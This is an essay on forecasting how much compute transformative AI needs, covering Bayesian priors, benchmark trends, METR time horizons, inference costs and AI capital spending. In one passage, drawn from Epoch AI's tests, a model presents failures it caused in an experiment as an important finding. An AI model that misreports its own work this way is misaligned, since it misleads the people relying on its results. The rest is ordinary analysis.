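With Cotra's prior, a long period without success reduces the gap. Other priors can leave the gap unchanged or make it larger, even when they start with the same average.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that three forecasters begin when the frontier is 1e23 FLOP, and each expects a gap of 9 OOMs on average. The frontier then advances 7 OOMs, to 1e30 FLOP, and no transformative AI appears.

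The first forecaster has a uniform prior. She thinks the requirement is equally likely to be in any OOM between 1e23 and 1e41 and is certain that it is no higher. The second has an exponential prior, so he thinks each further OOM has the same chance of success, however many have already failed. The third has a heavy-tailed prior, which gives very large requirements a substantial probability. She uses a Lomax distribution with shape 2 and scale 9, so the probability that the gap exceeds x OOMs is (1 + x/9)^−2.

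Let S(x) be the probability, at the start, that the gap exceeds x OOMs. After an advance of t OOMs without success, the expected remaining gap is:

(area under S from t onwards) ÷ S(t)

The uniform prior gives (18 − t)/2, the exponential prior always gives 9, and the Lomax prior gives 9 + t. When t is 7, these values are 5.5, 9 and 16, respectively.

| Prior | Expected gap at the start | Expected gap after 7 OOMs | New estimate of the requirement | Chance of success in the next 2 OOMs, at the start | The same chance after 7 OOMs |
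|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to 1e41 | 9 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs | 3e35 FLOP | 11% | 18% |
| Exponential | 9 OOMs | 9 OOMs | 1e39 FLOP | 20% | 20% |
| Lomax | 9 OOMs | 16 OOMs | 1e46 FLOP | 33% | 21% |

In the uniform case, the estimated requirement rises from 1e32 to about 3e35 FLOP while the gap shrinks by 3.5 OOMs. The estimate rises because the failures have ruled out the lowest requirements, which raises the average of those left. The gap still shrinks because that average rises by less than the frontier does. Two people can therefore agree that the failures are evidence against transformative AI needing little compute and still disagree about whether the gap has grown.

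The Lomax forecaster's prior is less strange than her result suggests, because it arises naturally if each OOM has the same chance of success but nobody knows what that chance is. Each failure is then evidence that the chance is low. People often reason this way about a project that keeps missing its deadlines.

The averages also exaggerate the disagreement among the three forecasters, because a small probability of an enormous requirement dominates the Lomax average. The median gaps after the 7 OOMs are much closer together, at 5.5 OOMs for the uniform prior, 6.2 for the exponential and 6.6 for the Lomax. The forecasters also nearly agree about the chance of success in the next 2 OOMs, which they put at 18%, 20% and 21%. They differ more about how the failures should have changed their minds, since the uniform forecaster has become more hopeful about the next 2 OOMs and the Lomax forecaster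 much less hopeful.

Which prior is most reasonable depends largely on whether there is a credible upper limit. Cotra argued that evolution comes close to providing one. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the tiny jellyfish-like animals that evolution started from. Evolution was also an inefficient way to search for intelligence, because population sizes depended on how many animals the environment could support, and survival was a noisy measure of ability. She therefore gave a 90% probability that evolution's computation, or less, would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods. She could understand someone saying 75%, but not 50% or less.

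A forecaster who accepts this argument puts most of their probability below a limit, so failures will usually reduce the gap. But the 10% that Cotra left for even larger requirements would grow as failures accumulated. In the approximation above, it is 12% at today's frontier and would be about 29% if the frontier reached 1e38 without transformative AI.

### What a failed run tests

These calculations all treat a training run of a given size as a test of whether that much compute is enough, but a run tests only the methods its developers used. A model can fail because it is too small or because its design is wrong, and the two failures may look the same.

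Byrnes (2021) made this objection to Cotra's update in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He supposed, without fully endorsing the idea, that human intelligence comes from an undiscovered learning algorithm that is very different from today's neural networks and simple enough for people to understand. If so, the lack of a transformative model trained with 1e24 FLOP shows neither that 1e24 FLOP is too little nor that investors considered training one and declined, because "[p]eople can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist."

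Byrnes also rejected the factor of 1,000 that Cotra had added for the inefficiency of human designs. A computer running the brain's own learning algorithm should need about as much data as a brain does, so how much data current models need isn't relevant. The figure of 1e15 FLOP per second already describes the brain's work in computer operations, so he thought a further penalty counted the same inefficiency twice. He expected a well-written program to need less computation than the brain figure implies. For instance, some circuits of about 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code for a sine wave. On these assumptions, he thought it plausible that training would cost under $10 million and that a mature system could follow within ten years of the discovery.

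This objection is sound, but it barely weakens the update as Cotra defined it. She was estimating the compute required with 2020 methods, and large runs are good evidence about those methods and their close descendants. A new learning algorithm would count as algorithmic progress. If transformative AI takes 1e36 FLOP with 2020 methods and someone discovers an algorithm that needs only 1e24, that discovery would provide 12 OOMs of algorithmic progress and close the gap at once. A forecast based on a correct estimate for 2020 methods could therefore be decades too late.

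Developers have also tried only some of the possible ways to use neural networks, so removing all the probability below the frontier is too strict. A forecaster could assume that, if 1e30 FLOP or less were enough, developers would have had only a 50% chance of succeeding by now. The lifetime hypothesis would then fall from 5% to about 4% instead of 2%, and the short-horizon hypothesis from 20% to 18% instead of 16%. For ordinary deep learning, 50% is probably too low, because developers have run thousands of experiments since 2020 and have strong reasons to look for methods that need less compute. For an algorithm that nobody has thought of, the chance would be close to zero, and the failures would be almost no evidence against it.

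Large training runs may test more than the exact recipes they use. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo compared AI with the invention of the aeroplane. Inventors of the 1800s didn't understand how birds soared or steered, but powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He argued that far cruder aircraft would have flown with much stronger engines. More compute should likewise make a working design easier to find, although it can't make a bad one work, just as an engine 100 times more powerful wouldn't have got Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine off the ground.

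If so, each additional OOM increases the number of designs that could work, and repeated failure becomes stronger evidence against low requirements. Kokotajlo drew a more optimistic lesson from the case of flight, though he called it weak evidence. He thought it reasonable for forecasts to use a brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime as a milestone. Measured by total compute, the field has already passed that milestone. Google's PaLM used about 2.5e24 FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the brain uses in 32 years on Cotra's estimate. Four years later, there is no transformative AI. However, Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to calculate the milestone, and the size of the network matters as well as the total compute, so this is at most mild evidence against his view.

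Byrnes has since strengthened his view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicted that language models will never become fully general and that a different kind of AI will replace them. He guessed that training it to human level would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics chip can supply. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system that can master almost anything, from farming to rocketry, and that nobody can yet reproduce.

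One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes conceded that very profitable technologies are rarely possible for many years before anyone builds them, but he offered a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also pointed to the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. These examples show why failed runs with other methods can't rule out a learning algorithm that needs little compute, though they don't show that one is within reach.

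Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that transformative AI could require a new paradigm and still not be far away, though some people use the same objection to argue otherwise. It reasons that the wait depends on how new the paradigm must be. Its list of landmarks includes modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason before answering in 2024. If the missing idea is about as large as one of these, it could arrive within a few years. If it is as large as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s, the record is a much weaker guide to when it will arrive.

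### Should the lifetime hypothesis recover its lost weight?

After PaLM appeared, some forecasters argued for dropping Cotra's update against the lifetime hypothesis. The update had relied on two observations, that nobody had built transformative AI with little compute and that models needed far more examples than people do. By 2022, large models could often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They had also become capable enough that training them differently with the same data and compute might conceivably have produced something much more powerful.

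Learning from a few examples doesn't show that a system is close to human intelligence, since bees can do it too. A model may also learn quickly after training only because it saw an enormous amount of data during training, and the lifetime hypothesis is about the compute needed for the whole process.

Dropping the part of the update that depended on investors would also matter less now than in 2020, when it would have restored probability to a range that nobody had tested. Developers have since tested that range with runs far larger than 1e24 FLOP, and for ordinary deep learning the results count against the lifetime hypothesis whatever one thinks of investors. The best remaining argument for the hypothesis is Byrnes's, that a much more efficient kind of learning is still undiscovered. A forecaster who finds this likely should give the hypothesis more than the 2% in the approximation above,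 but treat the extra probability as the chance of a discovery, which could come at almost any level of compute.

The strongest evidence that existing methods need relatively little compute would be models that learn to do long tasks without much long-horizon training. Cotra proposed a test to Filan using puzzle games that take a skilled person about an hour to solve and give no score along the way. If a model learned such a game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon hypothesis. Better performance on short tasks is much less informative, because both the low-compute and high-compute hypotheses predict it.

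## Reading capability gains as a measure of the distance left

Training runs that fail to produce transformative AI make low compute requirements less likely, but they can't show whether the requirement is just above today's frontier or far beyond it. The abilities that models have gained seem more informative. Since 2020, effective compute has grown by about 7 orders of magnitude, and language models have gone from writing passable paragraphs to writing software that would take a skilled person hours. If further orders of magnitude bring similar gains, a few more should be enough. Others conclude from the same evidence that the remaining gap is large.

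### Two readings of the same growth

Garfinkel argued for the pessimistic reading in 2018. He thought each unit of compute had produced less progress than people believed, and that they were also overestimating how long compute could keep growing so quickly, because it would soon run into physical and financial limits. He expected progress to slow fairly soon and people to be underwhelmed by how far the field had got by then.

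He considered this roughly the default reading, because in most fields people treat fast-growing research inputs as bad news. Drug companies worry about "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that they develop new drugs at a steady rate even though their research spending grows exponentially and their tools keep improving. They don't take the growing budgets as a sign that many new drugs are coming soon. Anyone who takes AI's growing budgets as a sign that transformative AI is coming soon should be able to explain why AI is different.

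One explanation he considered doesn't depend on capability gains. A forecaster could estimate from the human brain how much compute is necessary, show that the field will have that much before growth stops, and argue that this amount is nearly sufficient. Faster growth in compute would then bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. He thought it would be very hard to make all three steps convincing. Two years later, Cotra's report was a much more detailed attempt at the same kind of argument.

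The 2019 reply *On AI and Compute* traces the disagreement to a simple relation:

capability = compute × algorithms

A forecaster who learns that compute is higher than they thought must raise their estimate of capability, lower their estimate of the algorithms, or both. The right mix depends on how precisely they can observe capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute turns out to be 3 OOMs higher than expected, and that the forecaster's estimates had standard deviations of 2 OOMs for the algorithms and 1 OOM for capability. If the errors in those two estimates are independent and normally distributed, Bayes' rule splits the 3 OOMs in proportion to the squares of the standard deviations. The estimate of capability rises by 0.6 OOMs and the estimate of the algorithms falls by 2.4.

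The post's author thought that most of the revision should probably apply to the algorithms, as Garfinkel had argued, but left some room to raise the estimate of capability. In the comments, the author said they would agree with Garfinkel if the field had a relevant measure of capability and had known roughly where it stood and how fast it was advancing on that measure before the chart appeared. Another participant said that people who had extrapolated from their impressions of recent progress, without knowing how fast compute was growing, should expect powerful AI later than they had thought.

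### The share of the distance already covered

A larger compute gap can take the same time to close as a smaller one. Suppose AI covered a quarter of the distance to transformative AI in six years. If that took 2 OOMs of compute, the whole distance is 8 OOMs and 6 remain. If it took 5.5 OOMs, which is the growth in OpenAI's chart, the whole distance is 22 OOMs and 16.5 remain. The second gap is almost three times as large, but compute is also growing almost three times as fast, at 0.92 OOMs a year instead of 0.33, so both gaps take 18 more years to close.

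More generally, suppose a field covers a share f of the distance in T years by adding d OOMs, and every OOM covers the same distance. Then:

remaining gap = d × (1 − f) / f

years left at the same pace = T × (1 − f) / f

The number of OOMs, d, doesn't appear in the second formula. Someone who learns that past progress took more compute than they thought should therefore expect a larger gap, but they should expect a longer wait only if compute growth slows. If compute could grow by only 0.33 OOMs a year from now on, the gap of 6 OOMs would still take 18 years, and the gap of 16.5 would take about 50. Garfinkel's claim about returns implies longer timelines only when combined with his claim about limits to growth, which needs its own evidence.

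The share of the distance already covered matters much more. The table assumes six years of progress and includes the 7 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute since 2020.

| Share covered in six years | Gap if it took 2 OOMs | Gap if it took 5.5 OOMs | Gap if it took 7 OOMs | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 18 OOMs | 49.5 OOMs | 63 OOMs | 54 |
| One quarter | 6 OOMs | 16.5 OOMs | 21 OOMs | 18 |
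| One half | 2 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs | 7 OOMs | 6 |

Estimates of required compute imply how much of the distance the field has covered since 2020. By Davidson's median estimate, about 6 OOMs remain after 7 OOMs of growth, so the field has covered about 54%. Cotra's argument from evolution gives a rough minimum. If 1e41 FLOP would be enough, at most 11 OOMs remain and the field has covered at least 39%. If it had covered only a quarter, the requirement would be 1e51 FLOP, ten billion times her estimate for all of evolution. Someone who feels that AI has come only a tenth or a quarter of the way since 2020 must therefore reject her argument or expect each later OOM to bring a larger capability gain than earlier ones did.

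Later OOMs may well bring more or less progress than earlier ones. If each remaining OOM covers half as much distance as before, every number in the last column doubles. *On AI and Compute* gives a reason to expect more progress from later OOMs. By a rough count of neurons, game-playing systems like AlphaZero had reached the level of a blackbird, so advances might become more impressive as AI approached the human level. A commenter replied that blackbirds seemed far more impressive than AlphaZero, since they cope with the real world without first practising over millions of lives. The author agreed that they would rather have the blackbird, but pointed out that AlphaZero plays board games better than any human.

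Forecasters have no common scale for measuring progress toward transformative AI, so nobody can directly observe what share of the distance has been covered. Calculating that share requires knowing the total distance, which is what forecasters are trying to find out. A test could supply that total only if a known score on it would mean that AI had become transformative, and no existing test has such a score.

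### How fast scores have risen

The broadest measure of recent gains is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, much like Ho and colleagues' scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 166 for GPT-6 Astra.

Progress on the index sped up when companies began training models to reason before answering. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without such training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024. The best score rose by 6 points a year on the first line and 14 on the second. When the first reasoning models appeared, the second line was already almost 5 points above the first, equal to about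 nine months of progress at the older rate.

The date and size of the change depend on the analysis. In an earlier one, Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That was five months before the o1 series, so if the date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. But scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and so is any date that depends on them.

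Compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, both before and after the change. On the later analysis, each OOM of training compute therefore came with about 9 index points before reasoning models and about 20 after. Better methods and longer reasoning produced much of this gain. Still, the figures don't look like Eroom's law, Garfinkel's comparison from drug research, because steadily falling returns should have reduced the points gained per OOM.

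Claude Mythos is a test of what a much larger training run can add. Claude Fable, its public counterpart, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the index, 4.7 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier. That gain equals four months of progress at the recent rate. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, and Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend line. The jump was large for Anthropic, but the frontier did not advance much faster than before.

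Index points have no natural meaning, because the statistical model that combines the benchmarks also determines how far apart the scores are. The step from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 150 to 160, just as equal differences in IQ needn't be equal differences in intelligence. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

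METR has skilled people do a set of tasks to find out how long each one takes, then runs each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. It then fits a curve for the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log t)))

The horizon is the task length t at which the probability is 50%, which occurs when log t = a/b. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself take much less or much more than two hours on a task of that length.

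In METR's original trend, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but more recently it has doubled about every four. Epoch AI dated a 40% acceleration in this trend to October 2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared. When AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) came out, the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was 4 hours and 50 minutes. GPT-2 (2019) could only do tasks that take a person a few seconds.

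Because horizons are measured in hours, they seem to give the share of the distance covered directly. Going from 3 seconds to 4 hours 50 minutes took 12.5 doublings. If transformative AI needs a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours), 5.1 doublings remained after Opus 4.5, and the field had covered 71% of the distance. If it needs a working year, the share was 59%, and if it needs a 40-year career, 47%. The choice of required horizon matters less than one might expect, because a horizon twice as long adds only one doubling. At four months per doubling, going from a month to a year takes 14 months.

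These shares depend on the assumption that transformative AI needs only a long enough horizon, which METR doubts. In its January discussion of the measure's limits, METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, but much higher rates are hard to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and if even 2% of them were faulty, every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

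METR also has few tasks at the lengths that now matter most. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. A few unusually easy or hard tasks can therefore considerably change a strong model's measured horizon.

### What models still fail at

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring paid work. It gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At its release in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Agents failed most often because their work was poor, and in many other cases because it was incomplete. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

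This is the best evidence of rapid progress on practical work, though the best model still fails at most of the projects. It also shows how badly a single test can mislead someone who uses it to measure the share of the distance covered. In October 2025, about five years after GPT-3, such a person would have put the share at 2.5% and used the formula above to estimate that 195 years remained. Thirteen months later, they would have put it at 41% and expected fewer than nine more years. AI did not cover two fifths of the distance in a year, because many projects need several abilities at once, so a model can improve for years while failing nearly all of them, then start to succeed at many within months.

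Epoch AI got less flattering results when it tested models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, which the institute gave to six models. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October round, in which the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but a person would still have had to reject or revise every one of their outputs.

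A model that meets 65% of the criteria may have done much less than 65% of the job. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A person who can't spot a mistake like this gets little use from the rest of the experiment, however well the model did it.

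The next round had similar results. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings.

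The lack of any successes is less discouraging given that Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a task on making basic charts after Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and it now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. A test that keeps only unsolved tasks will show no successes until shortly before the last task is solved. The average scores are therefore more informative than the number of tasks passed, though they don't measure how hard the parts that models still can't do are.

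The ability to do AI research is especially important because AI that had it would speed up its own progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gives a preliminary answer of no, based on a test called InnovationEval. The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) is more impressed with AI's progress, and in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds the remaining gaps harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. But his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, where using a computer is just one task among many. AI could therefore meet it and still fall well short of transforming the economy.

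### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Most of the measures that show rapid progress use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, because training requires a quick and reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can test code or compare a number with the right answer, but it can't easily judge whether a research plan is worth following. Epoch AI therefore warned that the acceleration it had found may not extend to work that is harder to check. Its index and METR's time horizons also both rely heavily on programming tasks, so the accelerations they show confirm each other less than they seem to.

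Models may be much more capable on easily checked software tasks than METR's figures suggest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon on such tasks at between one month and several years as of March 2026, provided the AI could spend about as much as a human would cost. The evidence included a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Four months earlier, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of less than five hours on METR's tasks, which would still be less than a tenth of a working month after one further doubling.

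Checking helps during the work as well as in training. A model can test a program it has written, fix any mistake it finds and continue, so errors don't pile up over a long project. It has no such test for a strategy paper. Hong and colleagues saw a similar difference in Epoch AI's tasks, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included too much information, whereas a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

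The strongest evidence that gains carry over is the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. Its projects come from many fields besides programming, and people have to judge whether a client would accept the result. If reinforcement learning had improved only what computers can check, the score should have risen slowly, but it grew more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Some of the projects have parts that a model can check, and developers may have trained on similar work. The rise therefore doesn't prove that skills transfer to every kind of open-ended task, but it makes it hard to argue that they don't transfer at all.

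A forecaster could use Bayes' rule to combine this with the failures, starting with 50% on each of the earlier hypotheses, a gap of 3 OOMs and a gap of 9. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a score above 40% on the Remote Labor Index by now had a 50% chance under the small gap and a 20% chance under the large one, for a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Suppose also that the poor results on Epoch AI's own work had a 60% chance under the small gap and a 90% chance under the large one, for a ratio of two thirds. Together they multiply the odds by 1.67, which raises the probability of the small gap to about 63%. A forecaster who expected models to fail at open-ended work under both hypotheses would learn less from the failures and end up above 63%.

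High scores on checkable tasks should change the forecast much less. Mantell and Stewart use the example of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. The best models could barely beat it at first, but half a year later they won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That is a big improvement at a long task that requires planning, but the game has fixed rules and a clear result. Fast progress at such tasks was likely whether the gap was large or small, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

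### The cost of the gains

Higher scores would also be weaker evidence about training compute if they came from using more inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model) on each task. Reasoning models use much more of it than their predecessors because they write long chains of thought before answering. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that over seven years the models had grown about 4,000-fold and the text they generated per task about 100,000-fold. He suspected that METR's trend partly reflected this growth in inference compute, and that record horizons therefore showed "what is possible, but not what is practical," as Formula 1 racing does.

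He tested the idea with a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows as its spending limit per task rises. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, which he compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. At their cheapest points, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. But costs rose steeply as the models approached their longest horizons. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence because the chart covered few models and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, perhaps several times too high.

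He had argued two months earlier that reinforcement learning was an inefficient way to use compute. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, using 100 times more inference raised scores on a mathematics test from about 20% to about 80%. The same improvement took roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford this at first because reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total cost of training the early reasoning models. By July 2025, a chart from xAI showed Grok 4 using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. By his rough estimate, a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

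METR's public data on individual attempts allow a more direct check of the inference costs, and they contradict the rising trend. When a recent frontier model completes a task near its 50% horizon, the text it processes costs about 3% of what a person would cost for the same task. Longer tasks cost more to run, but hiring a person for them also costs more, and the ratio has not risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours.

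The two calculations differ because they divide different amounts by the horizon. Ord's figure uses the spending limit per task at which a model reaches its full horizon. That limit must be high enough for the longest and most expensive tasks the model can solve, which take people much longer than the horizon. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a limit of more than $10 per task. For the models in the comparison, Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

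Another test counts a task as solved only if the model also stays within a budget. With a limit of one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, nearly the same as with no limit. The data have weaknesses, since models may succeed mainly at tasks that happen to be cheap, and the prices are calculated as if models read about as much text as they write. But a bias that affects all models equally would change the level of the costs but not their trend, and the costs don't trend upward even when failed attempts are included. On this evidence, growing expense explains little of the rise in horizons. Companies could also spend far more on each task than they do, which matters for whether the field has an overhang.

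The low cost is most useful where failures are easy to recognise. At 3% of the human cost and a 50% success rate, a company can run a model several times, discard the failures and still save most of the money. If a skilled person has to check every attempt, their time may cost more than the model. Cheap inference therefore helps more with programming than with open-ended work, where models already lag behind.

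The case against reinforcement learning has held up better than the case about inference costs, but the slowdown it suggested hasn't happened. He saw room for perhaps one more jump from little extra compute after GPT-5, and assumed that pretraining had stalled. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen from 150 to 166 without slowing, and Claude Mythos has shown that pretraining runs are growing again. Reinforcement learning could still be as inefficient as he estimated, in which case forecasters should give its FLOP less weight than pretraining FLOP when they measure the frontier. For now, that correction is small. If half of Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning and forecasters ignored that half, the model's training compute would be only 0.3 OOMs lower.

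## Reading investment and market prices

Investment and market prices may contain information about how far AI still is from being transformative, which no benchmark shows. Technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, and some of them have seen models that the public hasn't. Bond investors lose money if they misjudge how fast the economy will grow. Both groups therefore have strong reasons to estimate the remaining distance well.

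### Low spending then, high spending now

Cotra updated against the lifetime hypothesis in 2020 partly because of evidence from investment and market prices. The hypothesis implied a large chance that a transformative model would cost only $30 million to $1 billion to train, which many companies could have afforded. It also implied that AI companies and the inputs to AI research were "radically mispriced". The value AI added to the economy would soon have to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, and economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra expected a technology so close to transforming the economy to be earning far more already, and investors to be paying far more for it, though she didn't believe markets are always efficient.

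If this efficient-market argument treats companies' restraint in 2020 as evidence of a large gap, it should also treat their enormous spending today as evidence of a small one. Wachter and Wachter (2026) make a careful version of this case in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They reason that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with investment, so the investment shows how productive their managers expect AI to be.

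Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster should learn from each argument. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that she starts with a 30% chance that the gap is small enough for a rich company to close with money it already has. If the evidence has probability a when the gap is small and b when it is large, her new probability of a small gap is:

0.3a ÷ (0.3a + 0.7b)

| Evidence | Probability if the gap is small (a) | Probability if the gap is large (b) | New probability of a small gap |
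|---|---|---|---|
| Low spending by efficient investors | 10% | 95% | 4% |
| Low spending by doubtful investors | 70% | 95% | 24% |
| A spending boom | 90% | 60% | 39% |

Efficient investors would leave a small gap unexploited only 10% of the time, so their low spending nearly rules one out. Low spending is much weaker evidence against a small gap if investors doubt that more compute makes models much better, because they would then miss the opportunity 70% of the time. If the forecaster can't tell which kind of investor controlled the money in 2020 and gives each a 50% chance, she should use the average, 40%, and the probability of a small gap falls to 15%.

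The boom changes the forecast only a little because companies might well have spent heavily even if the gap were large. Even if a small gap made the boom certain, the probability of a small gap would rise to only 42%. Raising it to 60% would require the boom to have had less than a 29% chance under a large gap. The argument from high spending therefore depends mostly on how likely companies were to spend this much without being close to transformative AI.

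A forecaster who dismisses the low spending of 2020 because investors didn't believe in scaling also needs a reason to trust their high spending now. The obvious reason is that investors have since seen capable models and rising sales, but the forecaster has seen these too and has already updated on the capability gains. Treating the resulting spending as separate evidence counts those gains twice, unless the spending is based on private information, such as results from unreleased models.

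### What the spending has to earn

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from about $640 billion planned in January. Wachter and Wachter, who include Oracle, find that spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and they forecast $755 billion for 2026. That forecast equals 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

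A rough calculation shows what this spending has to earn. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors require a real return of 15%. Every $100 of capital must then bring in $40 a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. They estimate that the five companies had $620 billion of capital before the boom. Subtracting a quarter of the existing capital each year and adding the new spending gives the following results.

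| Year | Capital spending | Capital at the end of the year | Extra yearly earnings needed, compared with before the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | $690 billion | $30 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $900 billion | $110 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | $1,430 billion | $320 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | $2,160 billion | $620 billion |

The companies need more revenue than this because they also have to pay their running costs. If those costs take a third of revenue, the capital in place at the end of 2026 has to bring in about $490 billion a year in extra revenue, and the capital in place at the end of 2027 about $930 billion.

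The leading AI developers are still far from paying that much for compute, though their sales are growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, as Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, a rate that would still increase revenue nearly fivefold in a year. The company made an operating loss in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second.

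Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, and OpenAI has committed $50 billion for 2026. Together that is about $90 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $490 billion. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, the total would reach about $310 billion in 2027, a third of the revenue needed by then. The rest would have to come from other customers and from the cloud companies' own products, such as search and advertising.

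None of this requires transformative AI. The United States produces about $31.5 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of the world's output, so extra revenue of $930 billion would be about 0.7% of world output, compared with the 30% rise that Epoch AI uses as its threshold for transformative AI. A March 2026 article in an IMF magazine suggests that data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion of capital spending by 2030. Even if all of that capital were in use at once, it would need to earn only about $2.7 trillion a year, or 2% of world output. Companies could therefore recover their money from AI that is very useful but not transformative, so a boom is quite likely even if transformative AI still needs much more compute.

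### What companies seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter turn the spending into an estimate of how much more productive managers think AI has made their companies. In their model, if productivity in the AI sector rises by some factor, the most profitable response is to increase the sector's capital by the same factor. They treat all the investment from 2024 to 2027 as a response to one such jump:

productivity factor = (I/K + 1 − d) ÷ (1 + 3d)

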